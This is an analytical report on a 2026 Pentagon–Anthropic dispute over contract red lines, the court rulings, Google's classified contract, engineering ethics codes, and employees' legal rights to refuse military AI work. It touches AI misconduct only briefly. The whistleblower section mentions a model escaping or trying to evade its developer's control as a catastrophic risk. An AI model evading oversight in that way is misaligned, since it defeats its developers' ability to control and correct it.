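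The formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. It barred the company from supplying products or services for national security systems, directly or through other contractors. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and written, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

OpenAI had signed its own agreement on the day of the deadline. By May the Pentagon had eight suppliers for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that all had agreed to "lawful operational use". Anthropic's refusal kept only its own later models out of the uses it objected to, although OpenAI's published red lines resemble the two that Anthropic had defended.

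### The Pentagon's case

Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. He argued that an AI model is a black box whose supplier could build in hidden biases or change its behaviour. He said this risk became unacceptable as Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations changed, citing its insistence on terms stricter than the law, what he called its hostile use of the press, and the question about Claude's use in the operation in Venezuela.

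Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations. He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer with minutes to respond to an attack could reasonably see it as dependence on whoever answered the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy, but if only the supplier can grant an exception, the supplier does make a decision during an operation.

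In court, the Pentagon moved away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and did not respond to the company's evidence on that point. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, focused more on what Anthropic might do later, telling the appeals judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that plans around Claude needs new versions. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one before approving it, but Anthropic would decide what it was trained to refuse.

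That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of a closed model, including those that signed. Anthropic differed in that it had said openly what it would refuse. Thayer accepts that invoking "national security" cannot end a court's review, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the operational risk he sees in such a supplier.

### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. The first law, from 2010, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Challenges to exclusions under it go to an ordinary federal court, in this case Lin's in San Francisco. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges to exclusions under that law.

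On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the designation under the older law, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

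Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, and Anthropic won on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also found that the government had denied Anthropic the chance to respond beforehand that the Fifth Amendment requires, and that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She relied heavily on the government's own behaviour, reasoning that officials who believed Anthropic might sabotage its software would hardly have threatened to compel its services, written that a contract was very close, or later discussed using its new Mythos model in sensitive work.

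Lin said that the Pentagon was free to choose whichever AI supplier it liked. A company that refuses a contract term can therefore still lose the customer. Her ruling only bars the government from punishing the company further for what it says.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account, sets out their reasoning. The law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority gave both verbs their plain meanings, reading "manipulate" as to arrange or control skilfully and "deny" as to decline to allow. Anthropic trains Claude partly to stop uses it objects to. The judges did not doubt its "noble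 intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It reasoned that the absence of a kill switch did not help the company, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions. It said Hegseth could cut ties with the company completely without examining every contractor's use of Claude. Any failure to give notice was harmless, in its view, because Anthropic later made its case and Hegseth rejected it. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

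Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law's definition lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function, so she thought the word must mean something similarly deceptive and hostile. In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

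The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, because the definitions differ, but the courts disagree about motive. Lin thought the Pentagon acted because of what Anthropic said in public, and the majority thought it acted because of what Anthropic would not sign. Hegseth's post of 27 February supports both views, since he attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and demanded full access for every lawful purpose. Anthropic could probably have escaped the designation by accepting the clause while keeping its opinions, which favours the majority's view. But Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and a department that only wanted a different contract could have accepted. The wider ban that Hegseth announced is also hard to explain by the contract term alone.

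If the majority's reading means that training a model to decline some requests counts as manipulating it to deny a function, any developer's safety filters could fit the definition, including those OpenAI says it controls. The Secretary would still have to find a significant risk, and nothing suggests that the Pentagon plans to exclude OpenAI. But a supplier that wants its model to refuse some requests now has to consider whether the Pentagon will treat those refusals as a threat rather than a safeguard.

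The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body that had supported Anthropic in the case, argues more broadly in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers. Its members sell to the government and have an interest in the outcome, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest, because the majority's definition covers suppliers that state their restrictions openly as well as those that hide them.

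Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and leaves an American company with less procedural protection than an alleged foreign terrorist organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

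### Turner's proposal for Google

A contract can protect a red line only if someone at the company insists on it before the deal is signed. In the months before Google signed, Turner tried to build a procedure for this, which he published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It combines a set of red lines with a seven-member Review Body that would examine government AI deals.

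Google published AI principles in 2018 that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, then quietly removed those limits in 2025. Turner wanted the Review Body to be harder for the company's leaders to weaken or abolish quietly, but also acceptable to its salespeople. He gave two of the seven seats to Google Cloud, the division that sells to governments, which is enough to be heard but not to win a vote alone. Members would step aside only from deals they had worked on themselves. The body could delay a deal by no more than ten days, and attorney-client privilege would protect its discussions.

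He also included provisions that he expected to lose in negotiation. One would have let a supermajority of the body take a dispute to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. That provision may be more important than Turner's negotiating tactics implied, because a review body that can delay a deal for ten days but cannot appeal above the executives who want it has little power once the ten days end.

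The privilege would let members speak frankly about a customer without fear that their words would come out in a lawsuit. But it would also keep the discussion from most of the staff, who would have to trust seven colleagues to object on their behalf. Those seven would at least know the proposed use before the contract was signed, which few engineers do.

One objection is that the Pentagon would have refused any contract that followed the framework. Hegseth's memorandum required "any lawful use", and the department had just cut off Anthropic over two restrictions. By April it also had OpenAI and xAI as alternatives, so Google had less bargaining power than Anthropic had in January, when Claude was hard to replace. Google did ask for limits, but the wording it got was "should not".

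The objection probably holds for the binding red lines. It is weaker against the Review Body, which Google could have set up without the Pentagon's agreement. If the department had rejected the body's terms, Google could have declined the contract, as Anthropic did, and kept its existing work on unclassified systems, as long as the Pentagon did not retaliate. That has been harder to count on since September, because the D.C. Circuit has accepted a supplier's refusal of an essential term as a reason to exclude it.

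Google might also have used the framework to win a weaker protection than a veto, such as control of its own filters. OpenAI says it kept that control under a contract whose main clause allows all lawful purposes, while Google reportedly promised to change its filters on request. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to accept some technical limits from a supplier that had conceded the main clause. A review body with ten days to examine Google's draft could have asked why Google was giving up both the right to refuse lawful uses and control of its filters.

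## What professional ethics codes ask of engineers

An engineer whose company has no review body can still appeal to her profession's ethics code. Four codes matter most for people who build AI in the United States. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, adopted its current code in June 2018. ACM also developed a code for software engineers, published in 1999, with the computing branch of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE has its own ten-point code for all its members. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a code for licensed engineers, who sign the plans for bridges and power stations.

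| Code | Knowing end uses | Refusing | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, 2018 | Should consider whether people will use the work responsibly | May decline an assignment on ethical grounds | Should report risks, and may need to go outside the company |
| Software engineers, 1999 | Must keep trying to understand where people will use the software | Must not approve software without good reason to think it safe | Must disclose dangers to "appropriate persons or authorities" |
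| IEEE | Should improve understanding of what technology may lead to | No clause on ethical refusal | Must promptly disclose dangers to the public |
| NSPE, 2019 | No clause | Must withdraw if a client insists on substandard plans | Must notify others when overruled and life or property is at risk |

All four codes are older than ChatGPT. NSPE's history of its code (2026) lists no change after 2019, and the IEEE Computer Society still posts the 1999 text. Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* mentions a presidential task force on the ACM code in 2024, but the 2018 text was still in use a year later. By contrast, ICE (2026), the professional institution for Britain's civil engineers, issued a new code in April that it says reflects the rise of AI.

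### Knowing what the work is for

Under the ACM's 2018 code, computing professionals should consider whether the results of their work "will be used in socially responsible ways". Under its stricter 1992 *Code of Ethics*, they "must attempt to ensure" responsible use. *ACM Code of Ethics*, an article by the new code's drafters in Communications of the ACM, explains that they preferred softer verbs because principles can conflict, and someone who "must" obey two incompatible ones breaks the code whatever she does. A late draft of the 2018 code contained "should" 76 times and "must" three times. "Should" also suits engineers who work on general-purpose models, since they can consider the likely uses but can't ensure any of them.

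The ACM code comes closest to giving engineers a right to know in its clause on the quality of work, under which professionals should respect "the right of those involved to transparent communication about the project". An engineer could cite this clause when she asks who the customers are. Her manager could reply that a customer's later use of a finished model is not part of the project, and that another clause protects client data and business strategy.

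Two more ACM clauses are relevant to classified networks. When a system becomes part of the infrastructure of society, the leaders responsible for it should continually monitor how people use it. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them often as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". A developer that cannot see what happens on the customer's network cannot do either job itself. It could argue that the customer does them instead, as the Pentagon does when it tests each new version of a model. The second clause also applies to misaligned deployment, where the developer's own staff can do the reassessing.

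The 1999 code, printed in full in the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, requires software engineers to report "significant issues of social concern, of which they are aware". An engineer whose company withholds an end use from her therefore does not breach this duty by staying silent, and no clause requires her employer to inform her. NSPE's code has no clause on foreseeing end uses, perhaps because people who design bridges usually know what they are for.

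### When an engineer may refuse, and when she must

The ACM code leaves the decision to refuse work to the individual professional, whose ethical judgement "should be the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment". This sentence appears under a principle about competence, so the drafters may have been thinking mainly of people who lack the skill for a job, but the principle also tells professionals to judge whether the work is advisable. A clause on security goes beyond individual refusal, stating that where misuse is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system".

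The 1999 code puts more weight on managers, who must not ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code or punish anyone "for expressing ethical concerns about a project". If companies followed those two clauses, staff could object with little risk to themselves. But the clauses apply to managers as individual software engineers, and a company that has never adopted the code can ignore them.

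The NSPE code gives licensed engineers less choice. Suppose an engineer calculates that a walkway cannot safely carry its intended crowd, and her employer tells her to approve it anyway. She must not sign plans that fall short of engineering standards, and if her employer insists, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. A separate rule applies whenever someone overrules her judgement "under circumstances that endanger life or property". She must then notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate", which for a walkway would probably be the city's building department.

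This duty applies only in narrow circumstances. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which applies the code to hypothetical cases, considered an engineer at a defence company who reported a subcontractor's excessive costs and delays without result. According to NSPE's *Duty of Government Engineer*, the board found that he had a right to keep pressing the matter but no duty to, since nobody's safety was at stake.

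An AI engineer whose managers release a model that she has judged unsafe is in much the same position as the engineer with the walkway. The comparison fails for an engineer who thinks the model works well but that the customer will use it to watch dissidents, because the design meets its standards and her complaint is about the customer. If AI developers had agreed standards for a safe model and an authority to notify, the NSPE rule that most resembles a safety check would therefore help more with misaligned deployment than with misuse.

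IEEE's members promise to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). They also promise to disclose dangers promptly and to support colleagues who follow the code. That support could help an engineer who objects alone find a colleague to join them.

### Weapons

None of the four codes mentions weapons. When ACM's drafters circulated their principle "Avoid harm", some readers objected that it was inconsistent with military and police work, where engineers design some systems partly to cause harm. The drafters changed the guidance, and under the final code, when harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible must ensure that it is "ethically justified" and minimise any other harm. Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*,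 complained that few people had discussed the changes to so central a principle.

This wording allows an engineer to work on a missile she thinks is justified, and it gives a colleague who disagrees a reason to refuse. The wording is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which is not built to cause harm.

The codes may also differ on whose safety counts. ACM's drafters wrote that "the public" meant all affected people, which includes people in a country where a missile lands. NSPE's code does not define the term. If it means only the engineer's own society, an engineer could satisfy the duty to protect the public by building a reliable weapon.

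*Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment*, a recent case from NSPE's board, concerns a fictional Engineer Z who designs equipment for loading live shells and bombs. The equipment makes accidents less likely and also lets soldiers fire more weapons faster. Z tells the firm that he or she will finish the project but wants no more munitions work. The board found this ethical, and would have found it equally ethical for Z to continue munitions work. It repeated its earlier view that following one's conscience is a fundamental human right that neither civil nor military authority can take away. But it said that if the firm could not accommodate the request, Z would "likely be compelled to resign". In a footnote, the board declined to judge the ethics of war.

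The board also suggested that staying might save more lives, citing an earlier case about a trainee who refused to design a water-intensive lawn irrigation system for a desert resort. The board thought he could do more by offering the client a better design. That advice applies better to someone who draws up the plans than to someone who works on a general-purpose model.

ACM's *Case Study* describes a fictional company that makes crowd-monitoring drones, adds tear gas to them, and then agrees in secret meetings with governments to develop lethal versions. Several engineers resign and plan to speak out, and the company sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements. ACM concludes that the engineers are right to speak, but that the lawsuit is also justified, because under the code anyone who breaks a rule on ethical grounds must accept the consequences.

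ACM reads its own code generously in supporting the engineers. The code's confidentiality clause permits disclosure of evidence that someone has violated the law or the code, but only "to appropriate authorities", and the engineers meant to tell the public. A real employee who relied on the case study could face someone who read the code more strictly, and ACM has already conceded that her employer would have the right to sue.

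### Licences and penalties

ACM can act only against people who deal with it. The only penalty under its 1992 code was expulsion, but the current code allows milder remedies. Someone who never joined has no membership to lose, and AI developers do not have to hire members. Since June 2023, ACM's ethics committee has been exploring how the code might apply to non-members. Doctors and lawyers need a legally recognised certificate to practise, but software engineers do not, so following software engineering codes is "essentially voluntary", according to Edinburgh Napier University's *Professional Codes of Ethics*.

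State licensing boards adopt their own rules of conduct, which overlap with NSPE's, and can suspend or revoke the licence of an engineer who breaks them. The licence also gives engineers leverage. Where the law requires a licensed engineer's seal on a set of plans, the work cannot go ahead until somebody seals them, and the next engineer the company asks would be risking a licence too. This weakens the argument that someone else will do the work if one engineer refuses. That argument is hard to answer in AI, where no law requires an engineer's signature before a developer releases a model or sells it to a new customer.

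The United States has tried licensing software engineers. NCEES, which writes the country's engineering licence exams, introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers asked for the licence, so few engineers had reason to take the exam. A licence for AI engineers would probably fail in the same way unless the law required one for some step, such as releasing a powerful model. Even then, it would do little about disputed military uses. Licensing boards enforce standards of competence and safety, and a board that followed the example of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) would leave the ethics of war to each engineer.

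Doctors and nurses have a protection that engineers lack. Under the Church Amendments, the first of which dates from 1973, American hospitals that receive certain federal funds may not punish staff who refuse on religious or moral grounds to take part in abortions or sterilisations, but they can ask someone else. The amendments name the procedures they cover. A similar clause for AI staff could name weapons work, but someone training a general-purpose model could not tell which of her tasks it covered.

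Professional bodies have not always favoured refusal. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) contained a rule against strikes until 2001, so engineers who stopped work together over a dangerous project could have breached it. The courts also limit what a profession can do in the public's name. NSPE once forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead them to cut corners on safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence and held that the ban was an unlawful restraint of trade. The ruling left individual engineers and firms free to refuse to bid.

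### Whether a code changes what people decide

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the ACM code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short ethical scenarios from software work. They told some participants to consider the ACM code when deciding what to do, and gave a control group no such instruction. The instruction had no observed effect on the answers.

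The experiment is good evidence that showing people a code doesn't change their choices. However, with 168 participants it could have missed a small effect, and the scenarios were hypothetical, so participants had nothing at stake. It also could not measure what a code does for someone who has already decided to object. The Conversation's *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives* quotes a young programmer who responded to the 2018 code by saying, "Now I know what to tell my boss". One comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that engineers could also use a code to support their objections when arguing with a manager.

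*Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) reviews research suggesting that company ethics guidelines can narrow what employees question, because staff may treat any issue not listed as out of bounds. Most such guidelines cover how to build a system well and leave out whether to build it at all. The researchers then had 16 people in four existing teams, three from companies and one of activists, play a card game about what could go wrong with AI products, and interviewed nearly all of them afterwards. Participants' sense of what was in "scope", and who held power in the group, affected which criticisms they felt able to raise. The researchers thought the game was unlikely to change any product but might help people find colleagues who shared their doubts.

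The study covered only four teams, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It does suggest that a code that never mentions weapons may make objections to weapons harder to raise at work, even though its drafters allowed for such objections.

### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

A personal pledge is a private code that its signers can make as specific as they like. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published one on lethal autonomous weapons, which the pledge described as selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. Its signers promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons, and called on governments to pass laws against them. DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg signed as individuals, as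 did Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research.

The pledge covers a question that all four professional codes leave out, and an employer can't rewrite it the way Google rewrote its AI Principles. A person's signature remains until that person withdraws it. But the pledge has no enforcement, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a signer has broken it.

That became important when Google agreed in April 2026 to supply its models for classified work. On a narrow reading of the pledge, the signers kept their word. Google sold a general-purpose model under a contract that reportedly discourages autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon used the model for such weapons. Google itself had never signed the pledge.

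The word "support" makes that reading hard to defend. A company that trains a model, supplies it to a military customer and gives up any right to veto lawful uses could well be supporting whatever weapons the customer builds with it. The contract's condition is also looser than the pledge. A commander's approval of a general plan might count as appropriate human oversight, even if software chooses each target and no human intervenes before the weapon fires.

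A signer can choose the narrow reading in good faith, because the pledge was written with weapons makers in mind and doesn't mention general-purpose models. But the signers who ran AI research at Google knew that their models were general-purpose, and they had more power than any engineer to ask for terms that would let them keep the promise. The pledge would have been much harder to read narrowly if it had also committed signers to supply no military customer without a binding ban and a way to check it.

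## Whether an employee may lawfully refuse work, and what it costs

A Google researcher who signed the 2018 pledge may have to refuse an assignment to keep it. Whether Google can dismiss her for that depends mainly on where she works. An American employer can dismiss almost anybody who refuses lawful work, while a German court would weigh her conscience against the employer's needs. British law gives her some protection, and staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to win more through a union. In all three countries, an employee who refuses to break the law is much safer than one who refuses a lawful task on moral grounds, but few of the disputed uses of AI are clearly illegal.

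### Grace Pierce and the saccharin dispute

Most American employees work *at will*, which means either side can end the job at any time for almost any reason. Courts in most states make a *public-policy exception*. An employer can't, for example, dismiss someone for refusing to lie to a legislative committee. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's decision in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980) shows how little the exception protects employees who refuse work on grounds of conscience.

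Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho. In the spring of 1975 she was the only doctor on a team developing a liquid diarrhoea medicine for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, whose safety was disputed, and the whole team agreed the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then, apparently after a directive from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original. She told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. She believed the company was about to demote her, so she resigned in June and sued.

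The court assumed in her favour that Ortho had in effect dismissed her over the dispute. It recognised the public-policy exception in New Jersey but ruled that she fell outside it. An employee has to point to a "clear mandate of public policy", which may come from legislation, regulations, court decisions or, in some cases, a professional code of ethics. Pierce had called saccharin controversial but had not claimed that it was harmful. Ortho could not test the drug on people without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the oath's general promise to do no harm did not forbid the preparatory work. The court thought "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could determine whether a project continued. It added that nothing in its opinion limited an employee's right to refuse work she believed unethical, but under its ruling her employer could dismiss her for refusing.

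Justice Morris Pashman agreed with the rule but dissented from the result. He listed four codes on medical experiments, including the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki. He thought Pierce should have been allowed to prove at trial that Ortho had dismissed her for following one of them. The majority replied that she had not relied on any of them.

An engineer who refused her manager's order to loosen a model's safety filters for a military customer would have a weaker case than Pierce did. The court distinguished an employee's personal morals from the recognised code of her profession, and the Association for Computing Machinery's code relies on members' own ethical judgement, which leaves the matter to personal morals. Many AI developers are in California, where courts look for public policy in the constitution, statutes and regulations, so a professional code alone would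 probably not be enough. Her best argument would be that the work itself was illegal, for instance because it served surveillance that a statute forbids, but she would need to know the end use to make it.

The FDA's role also complicates the comparison. The New Jersey court could let Ortho's research continue partly because a regulator would examine the drug before any patient took it. No American agency has to approve an AI model before a customer uses it, so there may be no later check on a mistaken release. That makes the engineer's refusal more valuable to the public, but it doesn't help her in court, because without a regulator she has fewer rules to cite. Under New Jersey's standard jury instructions for such cases, the judge names the public policy at stake, and the jury decides whether the employer dismissed the plaintiff at least partly for declining to violate it. If the judge can't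 name a policy, the case ends.

### The Nimbus dismissals

American employees have more protection when they object together. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not the employees have a union. It excludes supervisors, so many of the directors and vice presidents who signed the Google letter of April 2026 probably had less protection than the engineers who signed it.

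On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, demanding that it drop Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The Sunnyvale group occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and, according to the campaign behind the protest, about 50 in all. It kept the contract. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disrupting its offices, while the campaign said some had been bystanders. Workers then filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the 1935 act, accusing Google of unlawful retaliation.

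The protesters' first difficulty is the form of their protest. In 1939 the Supreme Court held that an employer could dismiss workers who had seized its factory in a sit-down strike. The board has since protected some short, peaceful stoppages on an employer's premises, but the protection weakens the longer workers stay, and also if they keep other people from working or remain after the employer tells them to leave.

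They would face another difficulty even if they had only signed a petition. "Mutual aid or protection" refers to the interests of employees as employees. In 2004 the board refused to protect nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home, because they were concerned about the patients and not their own working conditions. Engineers who protest on behalf of people in Gaza are in a similar position. A demand for the right to change projects would be easier to defend under the act, since it concerns the employees' own work.

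Even a strong charge takes a long time to resolve. In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees who had been active in workplace protests, saying they had broken its data-security rules. The board did not issue a complaint until December 2020, and a complaint only opens the case before a judge. By then an engineer will usually have found another job, and her former colleagues will have finished the project.

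### Conscience in German law

A German employer can tell employees what work to do but must do so reasonably, taking account of any serious conflict of conscience. The leading judgment, of 24 May 1989, concerned doctors at a pharmaceutical company who refused to work on an anti-nausea drug because it might help soldiers keep fighting after radiation exposure in a nuclear war. The Federal Labour Court asked whether the doctors sincerely felt bound to refuse, without judging whether they were right about the drug or about war. It then considered how to reconcile their freedom of conscience with the company's freedom to run its business.

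In May 2026, the Munich Labour Court restated the test for refusing work on grounds of conscience, in a case about whether an employee had to drive a "Bundeswehr tram" (ArbG München's *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026)). The employee has to describe a concrete and serious conflict. If the court believes the description, it may not examine whether the employee's conscience is well informed. It weighs how deeply the work intrudes on that conscience, how often that is likely to happen, and the employee's acceptance of some limits on personal freedom by signing the contract.

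The Munich driver had been a recognised conscientious objector since 1993. His employer ran one tram in army camouflage with a recruitment slogan, and he and two colleagues told management they could not drive it. In May 2025 he was assigned that tram, asked the dispatcher for another vehicle and got one. The company later reprimanded him. The court believed his conflict of conscience was real, but ruled that he had to drive the tram because an advertisement was far removed from armed service, which was the core of his objection. He had also been assigned to it only once in a year and three quarters. The company could easily have made an exception for one driver, but equal treatment would then have required it to do the same for any of its roughly 5,000 employees who objected to an advertisement. The court said it would have to judge a regular assignment differently. The driver has appealed.

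These factors conflict for an engineer who improves a general-purpose model. Her work may be even further removed from the shooting than a recruitment slogan is, since the same improvement also helps hospitals. But she does it every day, and a court that followed the Munich reasoning would count that in her favour. If she joined after her employer had begun selling to armed forces, the employer could argue that she knew what she was accepting. An engineer who joined under Google's old AI principles, which ruled out weapons, could reply that the company had changed the terms.

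An employee who is entitled to refuse work on grounds of conscience can still lose their job. In *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), the Federal Labour Court considered a Muslim shop worker who refused to handle alcoholic drinks. It held that an employer may act unreasonably by insisting on work that conflicts with an employee's faith. The refusal is then not misconduct, but the employer may still dismiss the employee if it can't reasonably find other work for them. A small company that makes only military software could easily claim that it had no other work for an engineer, which would be hard for a large developer with hundreds of projects.

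Another German case comes closest to the problem of unknown end uses, although it concerned a soldier. Major Florian Pfaff was working on software to connect the armed forces' computer networks. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq he refused to continue, because his superiors could not guarantee that American forces in Germany would not use the program, according to The Week's *A soldier's right to disobey*. A military court demoted him to captain. In June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court found the order invalid for him because he had credibly explained how serious his moral decision was, as DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* (2005) reports, and he got his rank back.

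Pfaff and Pierce both refused because of a harm that might happen. In New Jersey, the uncertainty counted against Pierce because she could not show that anyone would be harmed. In Germany, the army's failure to rule out the use helped explain why Pfaff could not in good conscience continue. The German approach is better for an engineer who cannot learn what a classified customer does with her model. But Pfaff won as a soldier bound by military orders, and a civilian employee would have to go through the balancing test.

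### Protected belief in Britain

In Britain the Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate against people because of their religion or philosophical belief. A 2009 appeal ruling set the test for which beliefs qualify. Tim Nicholson, the former head of sustainability at a property company, said it had dismissed him because he believed the world must cut carbon emissions. The tribunal held that the law could protect such a belief if he held it sincerely, if it concerned a weighty aspect of human life, if it was serious, coherent and worthy of respect in a democratic society, and if it was more than an opinion based on the information available at the time.

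The last condition matters most to AI staff. A pacifist who thinks all killing in war is wrong would probably meet the test. A colleague who thinks Google should have insisted on firmer wording in its Pentagon contract holds an opinion about that contract, which she might change if the wording changed. So the law is more likely to protect an engineer who rejects all military work than one whose objection depends on the details, although the second may be better at judging a particular use.

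Even a protected belief doesn't guarantee a right to refuse. An employer can defend a rule that disadvantages people with that belief if the rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in London, refused on religious grounds to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples, and the council disciplined her although colleagues could have covered for her. She lost in the Court of Appeal in 2009 and at the European Court of Human Rights in 2013. Both courts gave weight to the council's aim of treating all couples equally. An engineer who declines weapons work doesn't discriminate against anyone, so she might have a stronger case, especially if her employer could easily move her to other work.

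### Whistleblower laws

Recent AI laws protect people who report dangers or violations, which is different from refusing to work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models to retaliate against employees who tell the authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The definition expressly excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so SB 53 does not protect an engineer who objects to a lawful Pentagon programme on moral grounds.

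The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But the Act does not apply to AI systems that customers use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so those uses can't breach it. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

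Older laws fill some of the gaps. Federal law protects employees of Pentagon contractors who tell an inspector general or a member of Congress about illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public safety connected with a contract. An engineer with a security clearance can therefore lawfully report such a problem to those officials, although she can't tell her colleagues. Unlike the AI laws, California's labour code also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law.

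These protections therefore help more against misaligned deployment than against misuse. Staff who find that a model tried to evade its developer's control may have evidence of the kind of danger SB 53 describes, and some of them hold jobs it covers. Employees who object to a customer's lawful purpose have nothing to report, but they can still speak up inside the company, resign, or try to get a right of refusal into their contracts.

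### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at DeepMind's London office have been attempting that since February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. In early May 2026, days after Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon, they asked management to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite the Union. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that they wanted Google to restore the pledge, create an independent ethics body, give each employee the right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, and end the use of its AI by the American and Israeli militaries. The CWU said that 98% had voted for the bid, but only its own members at DeepMind had voted, so the figure is weak evidence of the views of the roughly 1,000 people the unions would represent.

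These demands would give staff different kinds of power. The individual right of refusal is an opt-out, which Google could grant while continuing the military work with other people. Ending the military contracts would be a veto, and an ethics body could be either, depending on its powers. An opt-out could also leave staff better informed, because Google would have to tell them enough about each project for them to know what they were refusing.

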